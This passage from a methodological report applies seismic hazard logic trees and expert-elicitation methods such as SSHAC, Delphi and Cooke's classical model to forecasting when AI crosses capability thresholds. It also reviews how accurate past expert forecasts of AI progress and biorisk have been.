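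If the team gives this branch a weight of 0.1 and reduces the weight of every other path by a tenth, the mean chance of a crossing within 12 months falls from 20% to 18%. The time by which a crossing is as likely as not moves from about 20 months to about 22. In the long run, the probability of a crossing levels off at 90%. The median chance within 12 months falls to 1%, for the same reason as before.

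If the threshold is never crossed on one branch of the logic tree, that branch's crossing date is infinite and the tree has no finite average date. The team should therefore publish the probability of a crossing by each date. It should not drop that branch and report an average date "if it happens", because readers could easily mistake that date for the forecast.

The branch for a permanent limit deserves more weight if the threshold is replacing a whole research staff than if it is doubling the pace of progress. If the team finds no defensible argument for such a limit, the NRC's rule against token weights applies and the branch should have zero weight.

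The "never" branch must also include only futures in which the crossing never happens; a long delay belongs in a slow branch. The 48-month path gives almost no chance of a crossing within 12 months, so a company making a one-year decision needn't spend workshop time on whether progress will be very slow or stop altogether. For a government planning over 20 years, that may be the main question.

### Trees that grow too large

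Ten nodes with three branches each make 59,049 paths, and twenty make about 3.5 billion. Hanks and colleagues put the trees of past seismic studies at around 10²⁰ combinations, and the PEGASOS tree was larger still. Calculating a hazard curve for each combination can take so long that the team has time for only a few sensitivity tests. Hanks and colleagues discuss four remedies:

- Monte Carlo sampling calculates a random selection of paths, with heavily weighted branches coming up more often. Nuclear studies had avoided it because in the 1980s the results did not settle down reliably, but Hanks and colleagues thought it was worth reconsidering.
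- Trimming removes branches that hardly affect the hazard. It takes time, and it is awkward to ask experts to include every uncertainty and later ask them to delete much of their work.
- A composite model replaces the full tree with a smaller one that gives similar results. Analysts can then no longer trace the effect of an original branch.
- A simplified hazard model keeps only the main features. Such models made the calculations for PEGASOS and for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, about 100 times faster. But other people built them years later, so nobody knows whether the original experts would have accepted them.

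The NRC took a stricter position in 2018. It discourages trimming branches or merging similar ones, because the team might no longer own the model that produces the result. It prefers adding computing power or simplifying the calculation for distant earthquake sources, which leaves the tree unchanged.

Trimming a small tree can also distort the forecast. In the worked example, the 48-month path has a weight of 0.10 and contributes nothing to the 12-month probability. If the team removes it and spreads its weight proportionally over the other paths, so that the weights still sum to 1, the mean rises from 20% to 22%.

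An AI team would have little reason to trim its logic tree to save computation. Each path in the example needs one short formula, whereas a seismic path needs a calculation over many possible earthquakes. Even a random sample of 1,000 paths would usually give a mean within two percentage points of the mean over all the example's paths. The main problem with a large AI tree would be that the team couldn't explain it and would find it harder to spot mistakes.

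More branches don't necessarily give a wider range. The NRC notes that seismic teams used to weight long lists of published ground-motion equations without being able to see the range of shaking the lists implied. Several projects now start from a single "backbone" equation and scale it up and down, which makes the range visible. The worked example also uses one equation with different numbers in it. The drawback is that every path then has the same pattern of steady growth. A team that considered a sudden jump defensible would have to add it as a separate model.

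### The mean or a fractile

People who use a hazard study often want a single curve, and seismologists have argued for two decades about which one to give them. In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) argue that the mean is always preferable for decisions because it fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents set by safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

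The mean is the right probability to use in a cost-benefit analysis. If a crossing within 12 months would cost a company L, its expected loss is Σ wᵢ pᵢ L, where wᵢ is the weight of path i and pᵢ is the probability on it. This sum equals the mean probability multiplied by L. With a loss of $200 million, the expected loss in the worked example is about $39 million. Using the median would give $18 million, which leaves out most of what the team believes about the fastest path.

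In the same year, Abrahamson and Bommer argued for using fractiles (percentiles) of the hazard instead of the mean. Marzocchi and colleagues list them among the scientists who describe the hazard by its percentiles, and Zanetti and colleagues cite later work by Bommer in favor of something like the 85th or 90th fractile. Unlike the mean, a fractile has a stated level of confidence, provided that the user trusts the weights.

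Marzocchi and colleagues support the percentiles with a coin example. Tim has two coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three, two of which land heads 70% of the time and one 80%. If somebody randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins, the chance of heads is 54%. With a fresh pick before every toss, 54% is also the long-run share of heads. But if the same unknown coin is tossed every time, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. Earthquake hazard resembles the second case, because the site has one true hazard, which scientists don't know. The mean is therefore not the true hazard, and testing a study by its mean alone can lead people to reject a good model.

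This argument is more convincing about how to test a forecast than about how to act on one. Someone who has to bet on a single toss should still treat the chance of heads as 54%, and the first time an AI model crosses a given threshold is likewise a single event. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, defends treating the weights as probabilities even though no model is literally true. The case for the mean depends on a defense of this kind.

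A review from the National Academies Press describes another weakness of fractiles. An analyst can represent poorly understood earthquakes as random events spread over a zone, or as the product of faults whose number and position are unknown. The total uncertainty and the mean hazard are about the same either way. But the second version represents more of the uncertainty in the logic tree's branches and less as chance, so its fractiles are much further apart.

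The same thing happens in the AI example. If the team treats the doubling time as chance and keeps only the node for the distance, the tree has two paths, which give probabilities of 37% and 3%. The mean is still 20%, but the 84th fractile rises from 23% to 37%. If the team treats everything as chance, there is one path and every fractile is 20%. A company's decision based on a fractile therefore depends partly on how the team chose to draw the tree.

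Critics of the mean usually object that a few extreme branches can dominate it, which was much of the trouble with the EPRI and Livermore studies. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) reports that in 1992 Cornell suggested a correction for studies with poorly constrained uncertainty, which is to multiply the median curve by a typical mean-to-median ratio from better studies. AI forecasting has no set of better studies that could supply this ratio.

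Bommer and Scherbaum suggest fixing the probability and averaging the levels of shaking, rather than averaging the probabilities for a fixed level of shaking. The equivalent in AI is to find the date at which each path reaches, say, a 10% chance of a crossing, and then average the dates. In the worked example, this average is about 15 months, whereas the mean probability reaches 10% after 9.4 months. The averaged date is less sensitive to the fastest path but very sensitive to the slowest, and it can't be computed if the tree has a "never" branch, because that path has no date. For AI thresholds, averaging the probabilities is the safer choice.

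Designers differ in which hazard curve they use. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas mention both the mean and the 84th fractile. In Finland, according to VTT, a Finnish research organization, the nuclear regulator's guide sets the design earthquake from the median curve at a yearly frequency of 1 in 100,000. *Valorisation of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* describes using the median as a minority position in Europe and examines whether Finland should stop, which would be a large task because the practice is so long established.

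### A precaution that takes 12 months

Suppose that an AI company needs 12 months to move its systems to secure premises, and that the move helps only if it is finished before the crossing. The probability of a crossing within 12 months is then the chance that the company will be too late even if it starts today.

If the company accepts a 10% chance of being late, the three curves imply different start dates. The mean reaches 10% after 9.4 months, so the company should have started about two and a half months ago. The 84th fractile reaches 10% after 10.2 months, so it should have started almost two months ago. By the median, it still has about a week before it needs to start.

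For a company that is already late, it is more useful to calculate the cost of a further delay. If it starts preparing in three months instead of now, it will finish in month 15 instead of month 12. The mean chance of a crossing rises from 20% by month 12 to 32% by month 15, so the delay adds 12 percentage points. If being unprepared costs $200 million, the expected cost of the delay is about $24 million, and the company should start now unless waiting would save more than that.

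After the change of weights described earlier, the two probabilities are 13% and 25%, again a difference of 12 points. The argument about the 3-month doubling time greatly changes the headline forecast but barely affects this decision. On the fastest path, a crossing within 12 months is 83% likely, so starting today probably wouldn't help. More than half the benefit of starting now comes from the 15-month path.

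The analyst can safely subtract means to find the risk that the delay adds, but not fractiles. The median chance is 9% by month 12 and 27% by month 15, a difference of 18 points. If the analyst instead calculates the added risk on each of the six paths and takes the median, the answer is 12 points.

The company could still use the fractiles to see how far a better estimate might move the forecast. The fastest path has a weight of 0.15, so the company also needs a precaution that takes much less than 12 months, such as limiting who can use the model.

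## Eliciting judgments and combining experts

The worked example used invented branch weights. A real study has to get its weights from people, and the result can depend on how the team questions them and combines their answers.

### Four ways to question experts

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again, often for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a senior person to dominate. But if the answers converge, it can be hard to tell whether the experts have learned something or have just moved toward the group.

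The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified form of Delphi. Experts make private estimates, discuss their differences, and privately estimate again. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits. Analysts usually rescale the ranges to a common level of confidence. If an expert's best guess is 10 months and the 70% range is 6 to 16 months, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/70 to get a 90% range of about 5 to 18 months.

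Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. In the SSHAC process, the evaluating team itself builds the distribution.

| Method | Contact between experts | How the answers become one distribution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Written and anonymous | Median or average of the last round | Experts may drift toward the group's answer |
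| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Usually an equal-weight average | Poorly calibrated experts count as much as good ones |
| Cooke's classical model | Often none | Average weighted by test scores | Depends on having suitable test questions |
| SSHAC | Long debate | The evaluating team builds it and defends it | Nobody scores the evaluators' judgment |

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare IDEA, Cooke's model and SHELF, a protocol in which the experts try to agree on a distribution. They know of no experiment large enough to show which works best. There is better evidence about some of the individual steps. For instance, research has found that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict how well people judge uncertain facts. This counts against SSHAC's practice of choosing evaluators partly for their professional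 record. Hanea and colleagues recommend a diverse group, and say that current advice for all three protocols is to use 4 to 10 experts.

They also recommend asking about quantities rather than probabilities when possible. An expert can give a 90% range for an AI model's time horizon next June, and a later measurement can fall inside or outside it. But if the expert gives a one-off event a probability between 20% and 40%, no observation can show whether the true probability was in that range. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for the limits, because this may prompt the expert to think of counterarguments, but would use only the best estimate in the calculation.

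### A script for one branch weight

In the worked example, the branch where AI's time horizon doubles every 3 months had a weight of 0.3. Suppose this branch represents all doubling times under 4 months, the 5-month branch represents 4 to 6.5 months, and the 8-month branch represents anything longer. In the proposed script below, the team leader privately asks each evaluator about the doubling time, which can be measured later, rather than the weight.

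1. "Over the next 24 months, how many months will the best AI models' 50% time horizon take to double, on average? Count only tasks with measured human times, and allow for possible new laws and chip shortages."
2. "What is the best evidence for a doubling time under 4 months, and what is the best evidence against it?"
3. "What is the lowest plausible doubling time?"
4. "What is the highest plausible doubling time?"
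5. "What is your best guess? Choose a number that the truth is equally likely to be above or below."
6. "How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?"
7. "Imagine that two years have passed and the answer was outside your range. What happened? Would you like to change the range?"

Suppose the evaluator answers 3, 7 and 5 months, with 80% confidence. The analyst puts 10% of the probability below 3 months, 40% between 3 and 5, 40% between 5 and 7, and 10% above 7. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly within the two middle intervals, 30% lies below 4 months, 50% between 4 and 6.5, and 20% above 6.5. These are the weights in the worked example.

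The leader then checks the result by asking, "Would you rather win $100 if the doubling time is under 4 months, or if you draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of them red?" An evaluator who clearly prefers one bet doesn't believe the probability is 30%, and should reconsider the earlier answers.

After a group discussion, everyone answers again in private. A SSHAC team would also ask, "Which defensible interpretation does your distribution leave out?", because its evaluators have to represent more than their own opinions. The team then agrees on a weight and writes down its reasons.

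The team could also check whether evaluators are reading critically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes an experiment in which researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. The experiment tested only one person, but it takes little effort to repeat.

### Cooke's classical model

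The mathematician Roger Cooke developed his model in the 1980s. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) gives the formulas. The model treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well the data support that hypothesis.

The data come from test questions in the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers when they respond, but the analyst must know them before calculating the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a study of food poisoning in which one question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

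For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and the true value should fall in them with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts how often it did and calculates

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions and sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i. An empty interval adds zero to the sum. The calibration score C is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as D. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

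Suppose two experts, Ruth and Omar, answer the same ten questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Ruth's count | s ln(s/p) for Ruth | Omar's count | s ln(s/p) for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.538 | 1 | 0.069 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 3 | −0.122 | 4 | −0.047 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 3 | −0.122 | 5 | 0.053 |
| Above the 95th | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 0 | 0 |
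| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0.364 | 10 | 0.075 |

Multiplying the sums by 20 gives D = 7.27 for Ruth and 1.50 for Omar, so their calibration scores are 0.064 and 0.683. Ruth's ranges were too narrow, since four of the ten true values fell outside them when only one should have. Omar's score is unremarkable, because a perfectly calibrated expert scores about 0.5 on average.

Ten questions are few for this purpose. Ruth's score would have been 0.006 if one of the true values just above her 5th percentile had fallen just below it, and 0.31 if one of those just below had fallen just above. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can identify only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that doesn't overburden them.

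An expert could become well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains everyone's percentiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The information score for one question is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of that range inside interval i. Suppose the extended range runs from 0 to 100. If Ruth's percentiles are 40, 50 and 60, her information score is 1.15. If Omar's are 30, 50 and 70, his is 0.55. Ruth's 90% range is half as wide, and her score is about twice as high. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, such as AI time horizons, the analyst would measure the range on a logarithmic scale.

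The analyst averages the information scores over all the questions and calculates each expert's weight before normalization as

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

where α is a cut-off. If Ruth and Omar have the same information scores on the other nine questions, Ruth's weight is 0.064 × 1.15 = 0.073 and Omar's is 0.683 × 0.55 = 0.376. Dividing by the total gives Ruth 16% and Omar 84%. Calibration usually dominates in this way, because calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude within a panel and information scores typically by a factor of less than 3.

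Some analysts set α at 0.05 or 0.01, and others set it low enough to include every expert. Analysts also commonly choose the α that gives the combined distribution its best score on the test questions, but this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Ruth narrowly passes a cut-off of 0.05, and one more bad miss would have excluded her.

The last step is to take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead is a common mistake. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a crossing is 0 to 1 year from now and another's is 10 to 11 years. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6 years, which both experts consider very unlikely. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews 33 studies, and in 18 of them the distributions produced by averaging percentiles failed a statistical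 test of calibration at the 5% level.

### The evidence for performance weights

Performance weights should do well on the questions used to set them. Cooke found that they had a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights on those questions in 53 of 58 studies from 2006 to 2021. It is harder to show that they also do better on new questions.

Clemen (2008) raised this doubt in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. His other doubt was whether the method gives experts an incentive to report their honest beliefs on each question. Cooke's scoring rule rewards honesty only in the long run, over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that honesty is rewarded over ten.

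Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, answered that rewarding honest answers to individual questions and finding statistically accurate experts are different goals. In his example, two forecasters give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, and both use ten levels from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A standard score for individual forecasts rates the second forecaster higher, at 0.835 against 0.665. Cooke concludes that such scores can reward terrible calibration. But anyone who knew both records would prefer the second forecaster, whose forecasts perfectly separate wet days from dry ones.

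Researchers test the method on new questions by calculating the weights from some of the test questions and comparing their performance with that of equal weights on the rest. Colson and Cooke review earlier tests of this kind, including two by Lin and Cheng and one by Eggstaff and colleagues. The data sets in the table overlap.

| Test | Method | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | Predict each question from all the others, 14 studies | Better in 9 |
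| Cooke, 2008 | Predict each half of the questions from the other half, 13 studies | Better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | Predict each question from all the others, 28 studies | Significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | The same, 40 studies | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | Every possible split, 62 studies | Better in 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | Predict 20% of the questions from the other 80%, 33 studies | Better in 26 |
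| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | The same, 49 studies | Better in 42 |

If there were no real difference, a result as good as 42 out of 49 would occur less than once in a million times. The results least favorable to Cooke's method come from tests that leave out one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue are biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they predict 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the method gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the predicted chance of heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, this makes the method look about a hundred times worse at predicting the results than it is.

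The argument is sound, but the example has only two experts with opposite views, so the bias may be much smaller in practice. Most of the favorable tests come from Cooke and his collaborators. They have published their data, and they say some of the other researchers' code gives different results from the standard software.

A more important qualification is that performance weights did better overall than equal weights in the 49 studies because their distributions were narrower. Their average calibration score on new questions was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Neither score is bad, but a study with ten questions has only two left for the test, which is too few to expose much overconfidence. A company that mainly fears being surprised by an early threshold crossing might reasonably prefer the wider distribution that equal weights give.

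When the goal is a single best estimate, asking experts for whole distributions matters more than how their answers are weighted. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of experts' best guesses had a typical error 1.46 times as large as the median of their distributions combined with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as the median with performance weights. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by only about 12% relative to equal weighting, even on the questions used to set the weights.

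There is stronger evidence that some experts are better calibrated than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score beat those of 95% of the scrambled panels in 20 of the 49 studies. If differences between experts were just noise, this would happen in two or three. They estimate that the differences might still be noise in about a fifth of studies.

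Performance weights can also do worse than equal weights on new questions, even when they do better on the questions used to set them. This happened in a study called San Diego, no matter how Colson and Cooke split the questions into these two groups. They suggest that analysts consider equal weights in such cases.

### Why SSHAC teams avoid a formula

According to Budnitz and colleagues, equal weights are appropriate only if experts are equally informed and credible, and are either independent or about equally dependent on each other. Experts in one field are rarely independent, so the SSHAC process relies on shared data and debate to make them about equally informed, which makes a simple average defensible.

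Experts can also agree more easily because they only have to accept that the final distribution fairly represents the views of informed specialists. For example, one AI researcher might expect progress to stall and another might not, but both could accept that a 25% weight on a stall represents the field's views.

Budnitz and colleagues allow formulas for combining expert judgments. They say the leader of a Level 4 study should use them to check what different assumptions imply, and may sometimes give an expert less weight or remove one. But they object to a sponsor fixing a formula in advance, because it might misrepresent the field and nobody could correct it.

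Cooke's weights would also be hard to defend to a regulator. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and the weights of seven of them ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. A SSHAC team has to explain its distribution from the evidence, and an expert's score on test questions doesn't explain anything about earthquakes or AI. SSHAC evaluators also spend most of their time deciding how much weight each model deserves, and a good test score is little evidence about any particular model.

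However, the SSHAC process doesn't measure whether its evaluators are overconfident. About three quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data would fail a statistical test of calibration at the 5% level, and seismologists and AI researchers may be no better. Debate might correct some overconfidence, but a team can't tell whether it has without scoring its members.

### Test questions for AI experts

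Seismologists can't wait for a once-in-10,000-years earthquake to find out which experts were right, but AI researchers get new results every few months, so a team could ask test questions at its first workshop and know many of the answers by the third. The examples below are proposals.

| Test question | When the answer is available | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| What score did a named older model get on an unpublished hacking test? | Immediately | Laboratory staff may already know |
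| How long did skilled people take to complete a task that an evaluator has timed but not published? | Immediately | Says little about future progress |
| What will the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index be in four months? | In four months | One new model may decide several answers |
| What share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks will agents complete in OpenAI's next report? | When OpenAI publishes it | OpenAI might change the tasks or not publish |

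The calibration score assumes that an expert's errors are independent, and in AI they often won't be. If all ten questions concern the next generation of models and that generation is unexpectedly good, an expert's estimates could all be too low. If the errors were perfectly correlated, even a perfectly calibrated expert would have a 5% chance of scoring almost zero because all ten answers were above the expert's 95th percentiles. The team should therefore mix subjects, developers and dates, and include unpublished results from older models.

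Skill on these questions may not carry over to dangerous capability thresholds. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarizes a long dispute about this. Bolger and Rowe argue that test questions mostly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about a subject can outscore a more accurate but overconfident specialist. They see no reason to expect this advantage to extend to the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to measure calibration, not accuracy, and that there is no reason to think calibration doesn't carry over.

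Cross-validation can't settle this, because it only tests whether performance on some answerable questions predicts performance on others. How well the skill carries over probably depends on how similar the questions are. Someone who is good at forecasting test scores four months ahead may also be good at forecasting them a year ahead. But the date when AI can replace a company's research staff depends on whether current trends break and whether test scores translate into real work. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing only where people understand the specific causes well. They also think every kind of expertise is weakest when there is little relevant history and the causes are poorly understood.

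Small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose an expert gives 100 unrelated events a 1% chance each, but the true chance is 3%. At most one of the events would still happen about 19% of the time, which would make the expert look well calibrated. No AI study could ask enough questions to measure how accurately experts estimate such small probabilities.

An AI study could still show evaluators their own scores on the test questions before they give their final estimates, so that someone like Ruth could widen her ranges. The team would then settle the branch weights by debate and use Cooke's weights only as a sensitivity test. Suppose Ruth gives a 40% chance of a crossing within a year and Omar gives 10%. Equal weights give 25%, and Cooke's weights give about 15%. If a company would start its security work at 10%, both forecasts lead to the same decision. If its threshold is 20%,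 the team needs to find out why Ruth and Omar disagree, because ten test questions are too few to show whose estimate is better.

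## How expert forecasts of AI have performed

A SSHAC team for AI would recruit its evaluators and proponents largely from people who already forecast AI progress. Researchers have scored enough forecasts to show the typical errors of such people. Most forecasters expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, but in one case forecasters expected AI to be far more useful in practice than it was.

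### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They predicted, among other things, when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh's site.

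*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a summary of the same study, reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. The researchers then tested current models and found that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. The median forecast, made only a few months before that date, was off by more than five years.

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists. A government that relied on these answers would have expected at least five years to prepare for a fivefold increase in risk. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and they expected safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material to cut it to 0.4%.

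Parry, Williams and colleagues report an error in the opposite direction in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use AI models from summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

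| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but at a 27% success rate about 20 people would have succeeded. The virologists' forecasts were the worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With so few forecasters in each category, some of the difference between categories may be due to chance.

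By the summer of the trial, AI had matched virologists on the troubleshooting test, but novices did no better in the laboratory with AI than without it. Experts had expected AI to reach that score later and to give more practical help.

The risk estimates from the two surveys are also hard to reconcile. Experts in the earlier survey expected the yearly risk to reach 1.5% once AI passed the virology test. Forecasters in the later one gave a median of only 0.3% for 2028, even though AI had already passed it. The later definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate. Different people answered the two surveys, so it is unclear whether the 1.5% was too high or the later group gave the test too little importance.

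After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that the AI group would have a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat of the trial. The middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range is narrow, given that chance alone could easily move the result by three percentage points in groups of this size and that the AI models would be newer. The forecasters may have anchored on the number they had just seen.

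### Test scores, revenue and risk levels

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people who were not typical of AI experts. The organizers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Such a group seems more likely than most to expect too much progress.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
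|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were good overall, but among the tests, the largest error was on the one for hacking, the subject closest to a dangerous capability threshold. According to Epoch, some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the test was instead of extrapolating from its past scores.

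The respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these probabilities is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are weak evidence, but they show no sign of skill at predicting threshold crossings.

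Many respondents had doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with basic training create a biological or similar threat. Epoch thinks GPT-5.2 met that standard. The laboratory trial found no significant help from models released earlier in the same year, so OpenAI's higher risk level may partly reflect precaution. A forecaster who was wrong about the company's decision could therefore still have been nearly right about what the models could do.

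Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts in October. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Advances that these leaders predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

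| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

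Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most other forecasters' but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two percentage points. When a score is growing exponentially, that rise is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

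His scoring is informal, and his misses are not independent, since a single surprise about training models on mathematics and programming could explain both of his worst forecasts. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

At least one well-known forecast, *AI 2027*, was too fast. In this 2025 scenario, AI takes over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that their scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a development predicted to take 12 months would take 16. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion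 a year in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

It is also unclear who forecasts best. Superforecasters did worst in Todd's comparison but best on the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. These results may differ because superforecasters usually stay close to past rates of change, which makes them less accurate when a trend accelerates than when little happens. If so, a SSHAC team that weighted its members by their scores on slow-moving questions might favor people who forecast accelerating trends poorly.

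### A Millennium Prize Problem

Experts underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

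The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, included a similar question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers collected in August and September 2025 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

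OpenAI's solution came about a year later, which is consistent with an answer of 60% over 15 years. But at a constant rate, that answer implies only a 6% chance in the first year. Most people would have expected the chance to grow over time, so their implied probability for the first year would be even lower. Todd himself gave 7% by December 2027.

Murphy and colleagues also found that, across all questions, about half the uncertainty in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from individual experts' own uncertainty. A team that collected only experts' best guesses would therefore miss about half of the total uncertainty.

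Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### What the latest panel expects

Most of LEAP's questions are still open. In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the AI-driven harm event described earlier, which would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives roughly a 15% chance of an event by 2031.

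The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release by 2030. They gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and 1% if it progresses rapidly. They put the chances by 2100 at 2% and 10%.

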